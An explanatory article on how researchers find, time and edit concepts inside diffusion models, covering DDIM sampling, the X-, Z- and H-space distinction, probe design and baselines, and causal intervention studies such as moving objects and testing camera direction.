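# Probing the latent spaces of diffusion models: how concepts are found, timed and edited in X-space, Z-space and H-space

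## How a diffusion model makes an image, and the three places to look inside it

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes images by starting from random noise and removing the noise over many steps. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open example, turns a line of text into a picture this way. Engineers train the network by adding noise to pictures and having it estimate that noise. The task doesn't specify features such as smiles, age or the distance from the camera to the back wall of a room. Yet the finished pictures contain convincing faces and rooms, so these features must form somewhere between the noise and the picture.

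Researchers look for numbers inside the diffusion process that correspond to a concept a person would recognise. They check at which step the concept becomes settled, and they change the numbers to see whether the picture changes as predicted. Practical uses include making a face in a photograph look older and reducing social bias in the images a model generates. Researchers must first decide which numbers to look at, which takes some knowledge of how the models work.

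### Adding noise and removing it

Training starts from a clean image x_0, treated as a long list of pixel values. The forward process mixes this image with Gaussian noise n, a list of the same length whose entries come independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1:

x_t = √α_t · x_0 + √(1 − α_t) · n

The number α_t depends only on the step t. It falls from near 1, where x_t is almost the clean image, towards 0 at the last step T, where x_t is almost pure noise. (Many papers write ᾱ_t for this quantity and use α_t for the signal that survives a single step.) Generation runs in reverse, from T down to 0, so its early steps are noisy, with t near T, and its late steps are close to the finished image.

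The denoiser is a network that takes in the noisy image x_t and the step number t, and outputs ε_θ(x_t, t), an estimate of the noise n. During training, the software picks an image, a step and a noise sample n at random, and adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared difference between n and the estimate.

The first modern diffusion models used this estimate to take one small, partly random step at a time, often a thousand of them per image. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, put the cost of 50,000 tiny 32×32 images at about 20 hours on one graphics card. Their alternative sampler, DDIM, works with the same trained network and ran 10 to 50 times faster. It also splits each step into parts that later work on editing relies on:

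x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · P_t + D_t + σ_t · z_t

P_t = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √α_t

D_t = √(1 − α_{t−1} − σ_t²) · ε_θ(x_t, t)

P_t is the clean-image estimate, found by solving the forward equation for x_0 with the denoiser's estimate in place of the true noise. D_t, the direction term, adds noise back so that the result has the right noise level for the next step. The last term is fresh random noise z_t, scaled by σ_t, which DDIM proper sets to zero. The step then has the same form as the forward equation, a weighted sum of the estimated clean image and the estimated noise.

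Suppose, for example, that a pixel's true value is 0.8, α_t is 0.25 and the noise is −1. The noisy value is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.866 × 1 = −0.466. If the denoiser estimates the noise as −0.9, then P_t = (−0.466 + 0.866 × 0.9) / 0.5, or about 0.63. If α_{t−1} is 0.36, the pixel moves to 0.6 × 0.63 − 0.8 × 0.9, or about −0.34, and the next step starts from that value.

In this example, an error of 0.1 in the noise became an error of 0.17 in the clean-image estimate. The general multiplier is √(1 − α_t) / √α_t, which reaches almost 10 when α_t is 0.01, so early clean-image estimates are poor. Because the denoiser is trained on squared error, a well-trained one gives a P_t that approximates the average of all the clean images that could have produced x_t (statisticians call this the posterior mean). Near pure noise, a great many images fit, so the estimate is blurry.

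Setting σ_t to zero also makes the whole run deterministic, so the starting noise x_T fixes the finished image. Song and colleagues found that the same x_T gave images with similar high-level features whether the sampler took few steps or many. A researcher can also run the sampler backwards from a real photograph to find noise that regenerates it with very little error. Most editing methods use this procedure, called DDIM inversion, when they start from a real image.

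The split into P_t and D_t lets an editor treat the two parts differently. In *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) altered the network's internal state when computing P_t but left D_t unchanged. *GeoNaviDiff*, an editing method from October 2026, still builds on that scheme.

### Inside the denoiser

In most of the studies covered here, the denoiser is a U-Net, a network first designed for segmenting medical images. Each stage of its first half, the encoder, lowers the image's spatial resolution and usually raises the number of channels, which is the number of values the network keeps for each position. The deepest and coarsest stage is the bottleneck. The second half, the decoder, then enlarges the result stage by stage until it has the same shape as the input. Skip connections run from encoder to decoder at matching resolutions and carry fine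 detail that the coarse stages would lose. The step number is fed into each block, where it scales and shifts the features (see the survey *Diffusion Models and Representation Learning* by Fuest, Ma and colleagues, 2024).

*Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) gives the layout for version 1 of Stable Diffusion. The encoder's self-attention layers, which let every position in a feature map draw on every other, work on grids of 64×64 positions with 320 channels, then 32×32 with 640, then 16×16 with 1280. The bottleneck has 8×8 positions and 1280 channels, and the decoder goes back through the same sizes in reverse. All the values the network computes along the way are its hidden activations. They change with each image, unlike the weights, which are fixed after training. Newer models often replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, which has no bottleneck.

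Text comes in through cross-attention. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, run the prompt through a text encoder that produces one vector per token (a word or piece of a word). Inside the U-Net, each position of a feature map produces a query vector Q, and each token produces a key K and a value V. The layer computes

softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d) · V

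where d is the length of the vectors. In words, each position compares its query with every token's key, turns the matches into weights that sum to 1, and receives the weighted mix of the tokens' values. A position where a dog is forming can thus draw heavily on the token "dog".

Cross-attention alone gives the user no dial for how strongly the prompt should count. An early remedy, classifier guidance, pushed each step along the gradient of a separate image classifier. That required a classifier that works on noisy images, and labelled data to train it. Classifier-free guidance does without one. The denoiser runs twice at each step, once with the prompt c and once with an empty prompt ∅, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

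ε = ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅) + w · (ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅))

A weight w of 1 gives the ordinary prompted estimate. Larger weights usually make the image follow the prompt more closely but somewhat reduce variety. A guided step produces two sets of hidden activations, and a finding about one set may not hold for the other.

### Diffusion on a compressed image

Running a large network over every pixel, many times per image, takes a lot of computation. Rombach and colleagues observed that most of the bits in a digital image describe detail that people can barely see, yet pixel-based models still use computation to model it. In their latent diffusion models, an autoencoder is first trained separately to compress an image x into a smaller array z and to decode z back into a nearly identical image. The diffusion model then learns to generate such arrays. The forward equation, the DDIM step and the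 U-Net still apply, with z_t in place of x_t, and the decoder runs once at the end.

In Stable Diffusion v1, the autoencoder shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of 8. A 512×512 colour image has 786,432 numbers, and its latent, a 64×64 grid with 4 channels, has 16,384, which is 48 times fewer. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct images faithfully, and this doesn't require "older" or "further away" to correspond to a simple change in z. The diffusion model does most of the learning about what pictures contain.

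Some recent systems blur this division. *Semantics Lead the Way* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that denoises two latents together, one for semantic content and one for texture, keeping the semantic latent slightly ahead. At the end, the model discards the semantic latent and decodes the picture from the texture latent alone. Researchers probing such a model have to specify which latent they are studying.

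### X-space, Z-space and H-space

The phrase "latent space" has meant several of these things at once. Lakhani, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Methodologies for Diffusion Model Interpretability*, a systematic review, proposed three names to clear this up:

- X-space is the sequence of noisy images, x_T to x_0, in a model that works directly on pixels.
- Z-space is the sequence of noisy compressed latents, z_T to z_0, in a latent diffusion model.
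- H-space is the set of hidden activations inside the denoiser, for every layer and every step.

The denoiser's inputs and outputs are in X-space or Z-space, and H-space lies between input and output. Lakhani and colleagues searched the literature in late March 2025, so later work is missing. They screened 1,489 records and kept 81 studies, of which 35 analysed a latent space: 20 H-space, 10 Z-space and 5 X-space. Diffusion transformers appeared only four times in their tally of architectures, so their evidence is mostly about U-Nets.

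The review's "H-space" is easily confused with "h-space", an older term that Kwon and colleagues coined for the bottleneck activations alone. They reported that the same shift in h-space has the same effect on different images, and that combining shifts combines their effects. Many papers use the name in this narrow sense, including *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) and *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026), which steers artistic style from the bottleneck of a latent diffusion model. Kwon's h-space is only one layer of H-space, so a result about it may not carry over to the other layers.

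The studies are hard to sort even with clear definitions. The review by Lakhani and colleagues lists the work of Chen and colleagues under Z-space, but Chen's team read scene depth from the U-Net's self-attention layers, which are H-space by the review's own definition. In a separate test, they fed the partly denoised latents to the autoencoder and found little sign of depth there at the early steps. The Z-space label would therefore mislead readers about where the team found depth. The review also lists a 2025 analysis by Wang and colleagues, which used singular value decomposition, under X-space in its text and under Z-space in its table.

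Some studies use two spaces. In *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023) edit the noisy image x_t, so the review files the paper under X-space. But they choose the direction of the edit by looking at how the network's feature maps respond. The counts of 20, 10 and 5 are therefore best treated as approximate. For any single study, it is more useful to ask which array the researchers read from and which they changed.

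### How big each space is

The word "bottleneck" suggests a tight squeeze, which is partly right for pixel models. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues, 2023) uses a face model whose images have 196,608 values (3×256×256) and whose bottleneck has 32,768 (512×8×8), a sixth as many.

In Stable Diffusion v1, by contrast, the bottleneck is larger than the latent. It has 1280×8×8 = 81,920 numbers, five times as many as the latent's 4×64×64 = 16,384. The first encoder stage, at 320×64×64, has 80 times as many numbers as the latent. The bottleneck is narrow only in space. It has 64 positions, each covering a large patch of the picture, but each position has 1280 numbers to represent its patch.

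These figures are for one step, but activations change at every step. A full record of the bottleneck over the 15 steps Chen and colleagues used is about 1.2 million numbers per image. With so many numbers and only a few hundred labelled images, a classifier can easily find patterns that occur in the sample only by chance.

### A different arrangement of the same information

Although H-space is larger, its activations contain no information about the image beyond what is already in the denoiser's inputs. The denoiser computes the bottleneck activation h_t from x_t, the step number t and, if there is one, the prompt c, so h_t = f(x_t, t, c). If a simple classifier g can predict from h_t whether a face will smile, then g(f(x_t, t, c)) makes the same prediction from the inputs, with the same accuracy.

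The concept can be easier to read from the bottleneck because the classifier g can be linear, a weighted sum of the activations, while the combined function includes half of a U-Net. Haas and colleagues computed a "smile" direction as the average difference between smiling and non-smiling samples. With bottleneck activations, the direction stabilized after a few labelled examples, while a similar result with the starting noise x_T took more than 200. They judged this by eye for one attribute, and they used bottleneck activations from all the steps but only the first noise vector. Still, the result fits the idea that the network rearranges its input into a form in which some concepts are easy to separate.

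In a text-to-image model the prompt is also an input to f, so a classifier that appears to detect a forming smile may partly be picking up the word "smiling". h_t also need not preserve everything in x_t, because the skip connections carry information around the bottleneck. The bottleneck therefore strongly influences the image but does not fully determine it. When Haas and colleagues swapped the bottleneck activations of two faces at every step and kept the noise fixed, high-level traits such as gender switched between the images but the backgrounds did not.

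### The comparison with GANs

Researchers took much of this field's vocabulary, and many of their hopes for it, from an earlier kind of image generator, the generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN has a generator that makes images and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. The generator turns one vector, commonly of around 512 numbers, into an image in a single pass. Apart from some added noise, that vector determines the whole image. Researchers found directions for age, pose or glasses in the small space of these vectors, and "latent space" came to mean a compact map of possible images.

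In a diffusion model run with DDIM, the starting noise x_T also fixes the whole image. But in the face model above, x_T has 384 times as many numbers as a typical GAN vector, and it is far less orderly. Schaerf (2025), in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, examined the candidate latent spaces in text-to-image models and judged that small changes to the starting noise soon lead to a completely different picture. Song and colleagues reported smooth, meaningful blends between two starting points, though in models without text prompts. Schaerf based the ratings on a handful of example images, so the disagreement may be due to differences in the models and the size of the changes.

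The hidden activations come closer to what people liked about GANs, but they too match it only partly. Schaerf inserted the activations of one image into the generation of another, one layer at a time. In almost every model, separate layers controlled the picture's structure, its content, and its surface detail and colour. No single layer determined the whole image, and the layers responsible for each aspect differed from model to model. *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space* (2024) cites an earlier comparison of colours, in which distances in the latent space of StyleGAN, a well-known GAN, mirrored human judgements of similarity, while distances in diffusion models did not. Finding a direction for "smile" at the bottleneck is therefore good evidence about how the model represents smiles, but rather weak evidence that the space as a whole is orderly.

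Which space to use depends on the job:

| Space | Good for | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| X-space (noisy images) | Starting from a real photograph by DDIM inversion; editing without touching the network's internals | Large, and a direction may take hundreds of labelled examples |
| Z-space (noisy latents) | The same jobs in latent diffusion models, at a fraction of the size; decoding a preview at any step | Early previews look like noise, and the autoencoder's training does not arrange z by concept |
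| H-space (hidden activations) | Reading concepts with simple classifiers; finding edit directions from few examples | The researcher must choose a layer and a step, and no single layer fixes the whole image |

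## Training a probe on hidden activations and testing whether the model uses what it finds

Hidden activations are long arrays of numbers, and nobody can spot a smile or a back wall in them by eye, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier or regressor that predicts a property of the finished picture from the activations. If the probe works on images outside its training set, the activations contain information about the property in a form simple enough for the probe to use.

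Finding information with a probe doesn't show that the denoiser uses it to make the image. A car's exhaust temperature is a decent guide to how hard the engine is working, but heating the exhaust won't make the car go faster. To test whether the denoiser uses the information, researchers have to change the activations while the image is forming and see whether it changes as predicted.

### The procedure

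Most probing studies follow roughly the same steps:

1. Generate a set of images, and save the prompt and starting noise of each to allow exact reruns.
2. During generation, store the denoiser's activations at the layers and steps of interest.
3. Label the finished images with the property, either by hand or with another model.
4. Fit a probe for each layer and step, usually a linear one, and score it on held-out images.
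5. Fit the same kind of probe to baselines, such as a network with random weights, the denoiser's noisy input and its clean-image estimate.
6. Rerun the generation with altered activations, and check the finished pictures.

Storing the activations takes a lot of space. Stable Diffusion v1 has 16 self-attention layers, which together output about 11.6 million numbers at each step. Saving all of them for 15 steps and 617 images, the size of the study described below, would take over 200 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Researchers can reduce this by saving only a few layers and steps, or by averaging over positions when the property concerns the whole image.

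All positions from one image have to go into the same set, either training or test. Neighbouring positions have similar activations and labels, so if both sets contain positions from the same image, the probe can score well just by recognising the image. Splitting images made from the same prompt across the two sets raises the same problem.

### Finding depth and objects in Stable Diffusion

In 2023, Chen and colleagues used this procedure to look for scene layout in Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained without explicit depth information. They generated 1,000 images, each in 15 steps from a different prompt and starting noise.

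Two existing models labeled the finished images. TRACER marked the pixels of the most eye-catching object, and MiDaS estimated how near each pixel was to the viewer, on a relative scale. The team then removed images that were sexual or violent, visibly corrupted (about 10% of the set), or without a sense of depth, such as black-and-white comics. They also removed images in which TRACER found no object. That left 617 images, 246 for training and 371 for testing.

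The probes were very small. A self-attention layer outputs a grid of positions, each with a list of channel values a. At every position, the object probe takes two weighted sums of those values, one as a score for "object" and one for "background":

prediction = softmax(enlarge(W · a))

Here "enlarge" stretches the coarse grid of scores to the full 512×512 pixels. All positions share the same weights W, so the probe cannot directly memorise where objects tend to be in the frame. The widest layers have 1,280 channels, so the object probe has at most 2,560 weights. The depth probe produces one number per position, so it has at most 1,280. The team trained a separate pair of probes for each layer and step, 480 in all.

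They scored the object probe with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of pixels that the predicted and labelled masks share, divided by the total number of pixels in the two masks. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. For depth, they used the root mean squared error (RMSE), where lower is better.

| Where the probe reads | Step (of 15) | Object (Dice) | Depth (RMSE) |
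|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| U-Net | 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| U-Net with random weights, best result | 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Autoencoder | 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Autoencoder | 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The U-Net's scores barely improve after step 5, when the picture decoded from the latent still looks like noise. In one example, the probe outlined the object at step 2. In another, it recovered the layout of a hotel room by step 5, while MiDaS could not detect any layout in the decoded picture until step 11.

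The autoencoder rows come from probes on a self-attention layer inside the autoencoder, which received the partly denoised latents. The U-Net's activations contain no information beyond the latent, the step number and the prompt, so the score of 0.15 at step 5 doesn't show that the latent lacks the object. The autoencoder learned to decode clean latents, and a half-noisy one is unlike its usual input. The comparison supports only the claim that the U-Net makes the layout easy to read from its activations well before the decoded latent shows anything recognizable.

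The labels are also the outputs of other models. If MiDaS gives the wrong depth for mirrors, for example, a probe can score well by reproducing the error. Which object counts as the main one is partly subjective, so a score of 0.85 measures agreement with TRACER on images that passed the team's filter. Checking a sample of the labels by hand would show how often they are wrong or debatable.

### Moving an object by changing the activations

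To test whether the U-Net uses this layout, Chen's team shifted the object mask of each test image in five different ways, by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically. They then reran the generation with the same prompt and starting noise. At each of the first five steps, they adjusted the activations at each self-attention layer in the U-Net's decoder until the probe's prediction matched the shifted mask.

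The adjustment is like training the probe, but with the roles swapped. In training, the software holds the activations fixed and changes the weights to reduce the prediction error L. Here it holds the weights fixed and changes the activations:

a ← a − η · ∂L(probe(a), shifted mask) / ∂a

The number η sets the size of each change. The altered activations then replace the originals, and generation continues. Changing the activations at more than five steps made almost no further difference.

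The team ran TRACER on the new pictures and compared its output with the shifted masks. The median Dice coefficient was 0.69. If the intervention had done nothing, the median would have been 0.46, which is the overlap between the shifted masks and the objects in the original pictures. That baseline is high because the objects are large. For example, a square object 330 pixels wide, moved 105 pixels both horizontally and vertically, has a Dice coefficient of about 0.46 with its old position.

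To test depth, they shifted the whole depth map and changed the activations in all the self-attention layers at the first three steps. The median error against the shifted map was 0.63, compared with 1.02 for the unchanged pictures. The probe had an error of 0.53 at step 5, so an error much below that would have been surprising. In a few hand-made examples, they added a second object to the depth map and moved it further away. The object appeared in the picture and became blurrier or smaller as its assigned distance grew.

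This is good evidence that the U-Net uses the activations that the probes read. The team measured success on the finished picture with a separate model, so an edit that changed only the probe's output would not have counted. But TRACER and MiDaS supplied the training labels, the targets and the final measurements, so any consistent error in their output would affect all three. The baseline also shows only what happens without an intervention, not what an equally large change in an arbitrary direction would do.

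### When the probe learns the task itself

A flexible enough probe can succeed through its own computation, even when the representation is poorly organised for the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worked out a way to measure this for language models. Their real task was to label each word with its part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Nothing in the language model corresponds to these labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them word by word. They then calculated the probe's selectivity:

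selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On the real task, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy and a small neural network 97.3%. On the control task, the linear probe reached 71.2% and the neural network 92.8%. The difference between the two tasks, called selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and only 4.5 for the network. The network's high accuracy is much weaker evidence about the language model, because the same network could learn nearly arbitrary labels.

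Limiting the probe made it more selective. When Hewitt and Liang cut its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its selectivity rose to 16.6 and it kept an accuracy of 97.2%. A suitable penalty on large weights also helped, as did training on fewer examples for this task. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular remedy, did not reliably help.

Considering selectivity can also change which layer looks best. In one language model, linear probes were 0.6 points more accurate on the first layer than on the second, but their selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. The probes may be more accurate on the first layer simply because it makes the word easier to identify.

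*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still includes this check. It doesn't carry over directly to images, because images rarely repeat exactly, as words do in text. If a researcher gives every training image a random label, the probe learns nothing it can reuse on the test images, so even a very flexible probe will score at chance. Shuffling the labels therefore doesn't measure how much the probe can memorise, though it is still worth doing because a score above chance points to a leak between the training and test sets. Keeping the probe small is a simpler safeguard against memorisation, and Chen's probes were about as small as they could be.

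Chen's main baseline is a network with random weights. It has the same architecture and number of activations as the trained network, so any success in probing it comes from the architecture, the input and the probe rather than from anything the denoiser learned.

### When the clean-image estimate already shows it

Chen's team compared the U-Net's activations with the noisy latent. But at every step, the denoiser's output also gives an estimate of the clean image, P_t, which may already show the property. If it does, the probe reveals little that a researcher couldn't get from P_t.

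Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, tested this on diffusion models that turn text into human movement. The relevant physics can be computed from the positions of the joints, so no second model is needed to supply the labels. Ghorbani recorded the activations of every layer in two versions of MDM, for 6,000 motions from 250 prompts, and in MotionDiffuse, for 3,000 motions. Ghorbani aimed to show that the layers contain physical information missing from the models' estimates, but the results mostly suggested the opposite.

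The usual comparison seemed to favour the layers. One property tested was dynamic balance, which is whether the body's centre of mass, adjusted for its speed, lies over the feet. After 20% of denoising, a linear probe on the best layer of the 50-step version of MDM predicted the balance of the final motion with an R² of 0.84. (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction explains, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.) A linear probe on the model's clean-motion estimate reached 0.72, and calculating balance directly from that estimate gave 0.78.

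However, MDM computes this estimate from its activations and the noisy input, so the estimate can't contain information about the outcome that those lack. A better score for the layer could mean only that its information is easier for a linear probe to use. To find out whether the layer has anything extra, Ghorbani measured what it adds to a good reading of the estimate:

gain = R²(estimate and layer together) − R²(estimate alone)

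For both readings, Ghorbani chose between linear probes and small neural networks and tuned them the same way on held-out prompts. The table gives results for the same version of MDM at the same point. The jump figures come from a separate set of prompts with many jumps.

| Prediction based on | Balance (R²) | Fall rate of jumps (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation from the estimate | 0.78 | 0.15 |
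| Tuned reading of the estimate | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| Tuned reading of one layer | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Tuned reading of both | 0.89 | 0.43 |

The layer added nothing to predictions of balance or of whether the body was in flight, and both results held for MotionDiffuse. The estimate's lead over the layer on MDM came partly from extra inputs, because Ghorbani gave the estimate's probe physical quantities calculated from the estimate as well as the raw numbers. With the raw numbers alone, the estimate roughly tied with the layer.

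Finding no gain could also mean that the test is too weak to detect one. Ghorbani therefore added a faint artificial signal to the layer, strong enough to raise R² by 0.005 in a linear reading. The same analysis then showed a gain of 0.013, so it would have detected even a small real contribution to balance.

The speed at which a jumping body falls was the clear exception. Adding a layer's activations raised R² by 0.077, with a 95% interval of 0.051 to 0.107, and by almost the same amount on the 1,000-step version of MDM. The gain fell to 0.043 after 40% of denoising and was below 0.02 by 60%, as the estimate itself became more predictive. On MotionDiffuse the gain was only 0.025 and disappeared in one of two repeat fits. So layers can contain usable information before the estimate does, but here that was rare and short-lived.

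The amount of training data also affected the comparison. With 25 training prompts, direct calculation from the estimate beat every trained probe on balance. The tuned layer reading scored only 0.62 with 25 prompts, but 0.86 with 200. Studies with a few hundred examples, including Chen's, should therefore check whether the ranking holds as the training set grows.

Prompts can also confound a probe, since a prompt such as "a person jumps forward" reveals much about the motion. Ghorbani generated several motions per prompt and also scored the probes after subtracting each prompt's average, so that only differences between motions from the same prompt counted. Chen's team used a new prompt for every image, which adds variety but makes this check impossible.

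Ghorbani also tested an earlier claim about video models. Esmati and colleagues had reported that a linear probe on a video's clean latent couldn't tell physically possible events from impossible ones, and concluded that the diffusion model constructs this information itself. Ghorbani tried the latent of the video model Wan 2.1 on 360 test videos. Linear probes picked the possible video from a pair 50 to 54% of the time, close to chance. When a fixed calculation first converted the latent into the absolute change from frame to frame in each region, a linear probe was right 78% of the time. The latent therefore already contained the information, but in a form that a linear probe couldn't use directly. Chen's low scores for the autoencoder may also reflect the form of the information rather than its absence.

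A researcher could apply this to Stable Diffusion by decoding P_t at step 5, training a probe on it as carefully as the probe on the U-Net, and measuring what the U-Net's activations add. Without that test, Chen's results support the claim that the U-Net computes the layout early, but not that it does so before the layout appears in P_t.

### When a linear probe works without a linear representation

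In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue that a linear probe with enough features can succeed even if the network has learned nothing. A wide network with random weights computes many different functions of its input, and a weighted sum of enough such functions can approximate almost any smooth property. A probe's success is therefore not enough to show that the network represents the property as a direction along which its activations mainly vary, although people often interpret it that way.

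Suppose a representation consists of the two numbers of interest plus 200 unrelated ones, all of which vary equally. A linear probe can recover the two numbers perfectly. But a researcher who goes the other way, and predicts the whole representation from the two numbers, explains only 2/202 of its variation, or about 1%. Kutluozen and colleagues use this reverse prediction as a test:

reverse R² = 1 − (variation in the activations left unexplained by the properties) / (total variation in the activations)

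A few properties can't explain all the variation in a rich representation, so the team also calculates the highest score they could reach. For r independent properties, this ceiling is the share of variation along the r directions in which the activations vary most. The team then tests whether the properties align with those directions. Finally, it trains the probe in one setting and tests it in another, such as a different drawing style.

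These tests were first checked on a simulated network 1,024 units wide, whose input depended on two known numbers. Linear probes recovered both numbers perfectly, whether the network's weights were random or trained. The reverse R² was about 0.2 with random weights, 0.78 after training, and 0.99 when training also penalised large weights.

They then tested real image encoders on cartoon scenes with six objects, each placed by two known coordinates. A linear probe on DINOv3, a pretrained vision transformer, predicted these 12 coordinates with an average R² of 0.91. The same architecture with random weights reached 0.66, and a probe on the raw pixels of the image shrunk to 32×32 reached 0.995, so ordinary probe accuracy would rank the pixels above the encoder. The reverse R² separated the trained and random encoders more clearly, at 0.19 and 0.02, or 31% and 4% of their ceilings. On photographs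 of faces with 40 labelled attributes, the pretrained encoders reached 28 to 36% of the ceiling, compared with 7 to 11% for random ones. Pretraining clearly adds structure, but the chosen properties don't dominate it.

The study also shows that a random-weight baseline can score too low if its probe is poorly tuned. When the team used one fixed penalty for all probes, the random version of DINOv3 scored 0.33. Tuning the penalty separately raised this to 0.66, because random activations vary much less and a fixed penalty restricts their probes more. Chen's team used the same learning rate and number of training rounds for every probe, so a better-tuned probe might score above 0.30 on the randomised U-Net, though it would have to improve a great deal to reach 0.85.

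The reverse test can score an untrained network above a trained one. On dSprites, a set of images of simple shapes, DINOv3 scored 0.61 with random weights and 0.09 after pretraining. A few factors account for much of the pixel variation in these images, so they also account for much of the variation in the activations of a random network that stays close to its input. The test also gives a low score to a property that the network represents faithfully but along a curve. These scores come from image encoders, so they don't transfer directly to a diffusion model's U-Net.

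Trying the probe in a new setting is probably the easiest of these tests to add to a diffusion study. Ding (2026), in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, ran a similar test on probes that estimate the direction from which a camera views two spheres. Ding rendered the scenes so that the spheres' centres stayed at the same pixels while the camera moved, and fitted probes to eight pretrained models, including PixArt-α, a text-to-image diffusion transformer. For camera positions close to those in training, the PixArt-α probe had an average error of 4.5°, compared with 2.4° for a small network that received only measurements of the spheres and their shadows. At more distant positions, the probe's error rose only to 6.5° while the small network's rose to 63°, so the probe was evidently using more than those few measurements. With scanned household objects in place of the spheres, however, PixArt-α's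 error at the distant positions was 94°, no better than the 90° expected from random guesses.

### When the model doesn't use what the probe reads

Even a probe that passes all these tests may detect something that has no effect on the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes such a case in language models. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split a model's activations into features. They ranked the features by how much a probe relied on them, and separately by how much they affected the model's choice between "true" and "false". Changing the features that mattered only to the probe altered the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour. Other features influenced both.

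This is a particular risk for interventions like Chen's, which push the activations in the directions the probe is most sensitive to, because the rest of the network may not use those directions. Researchers should therefore judge an intervention by the finished picture, never by the probe's new reading.

They also need to rule out the possibility that any disturbance of the same size would do. *From Edges to Depth* (2026), a study of vision transformers, uses a simple control. If ŵ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the researchers remove it from an activation h by subtracting the part of h that lies along it:

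h′ = h − (h · ŵ) ŵ

They repeat this with 10 random directions and compare the damage. They also remove the direction in steps of 10% to see whether removing more of it has a larger effect. Chen's study would be stronger with a similar control.

Ding ran similar controls on PixArt-α, where the viewing direction could be read from a two-dimensional plane in the spheres' activations at block 6. When Ding erased the variation within that plane, the average error in reading the direction from the next block rose from 7° to 37°. Erasing a random plane left the error at 7°. Erasing six other directions in the activations, which together carried slightly more variation than the original plane, raised it only to 9°, although this changed the denoiser's output almost four times as much as erasing the original plane did. Later blocks therefore depend on this plane for information about the viewing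 direction.

But setting the plane to a new direction did not turn the camera. Ding used DDIM inversion to find the noise for 16 rendered images, two from each of eight scenes, and tested the eight images that could be regenerated faithfully without any edit. Ding then regenerated these while holding the plane at a direction 90° or 180° away. The edits changed the spheres' material, the shadows and the floor's texture, but never rotated the view by more than about 7°. Ding also tried changing the latent along the probe's gradient. This could bring the probe's reading to within 10° of the target, but it changed the spheres' colour rather than the viewpoint.

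The distribution of the gradient explains why Ding's camera didn't move. The probe read only the positions covered by the spheres, so 42% of the gradient fell on the spheres, which take up 5% of the latent. Most of the evidence for the viewpoint is in the floor, the shadows and the background, where the gradient was too weak to change the perspective. Repainting the spheres was an easier way to reach the probe's target output. Chen's probes read every position in the feature map, and the team changed several layers at once during the earliest steps. That may be why Chen's team could move objects when Ding couldn't move the camera, although the studies also used different models and tried to change different properties.

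## Choosing the layer and the noise level

A probe reads one layer at one noise level, and a denoiser has many of each. A poor choice can make a concept look absent when it is easy to read elsewhere. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, for instance, a classifier of pet breeds scores about 70% at the bottleneck and 89% two decoder stages later. Researchers usually choose with a sweep, fitting the same kind of probe at every combination of layer and noise level and comparing the scores in a grid.

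### How a sweep works

Most sweeps don't generate any images. They start from real, labelled photographs:

1. Split the photographs into training, validation and test sets.
2. Add noise to each one with the forward equation, at each of several steps t.
3. Run the denoiser once on the noisy image x_t, with the matching t and usually an empty prompt, and save the activations of all the layers of interest.
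4. For a property of the whole image, average each channel over all positions. For a property of single pixels, enlarge the feature maps to the size of the image.
5. Fit a probe for each pair of layer and step, and score it on the validation set.

One run of the denoiser produces activations at every layer, so probing 12 layers at nine noise levels requires 108 probes but only nine runs per image.

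Chen's team, by contrast, read activations during generation, and their results aren't interchangeable with those from a noise sweep. In a DDIM run, the starting noise determines the finished picture, so even a very noisy x_t contains information about the outcome. A sweep adds random noise unrelated to the photograph, so at high noise levels little of the photograph is left for a probe to find. A low score at those levels is therefore weak evidence about when a concept becomes fixed during generation, which has to be tested separately.

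Step numbers don't carry over between models either. The ratio of noise to signal, r = √(1 − α_t) / √α_t, is a better guide. At step 25 of 1,000, r is about 0.15 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 but only about 0.05 under the cosine schedule, another common rule for setting α_t.

A broad region of good scores in the grid is more convincing than one high score among low ones, because an isolated high score may be luck. If the best score is at the edge of the grid, the sweep should extend further in that direction. Researchers should also include the noisy input as a baseline.

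### Labelling pixels from a few dozen examples

Much of this work starts from *Label-Efficient Semantic Segmentation with Diffusion Models* by Baranchuk, Rubachev and colleagues (2021). They studied segmentation, the task of assigning every pixel to a class such as "mane" or "saddle", using pixel-space U-Nets, each trained without labels on one kind of picture. To compare 18 decoder blocks, numbered from the deepest to the shallowest, they trained small neural networks on each block's features from 20 images and tested them on 20 others. They left out the encoder because its features reach the decoder anyway through the skip connections.

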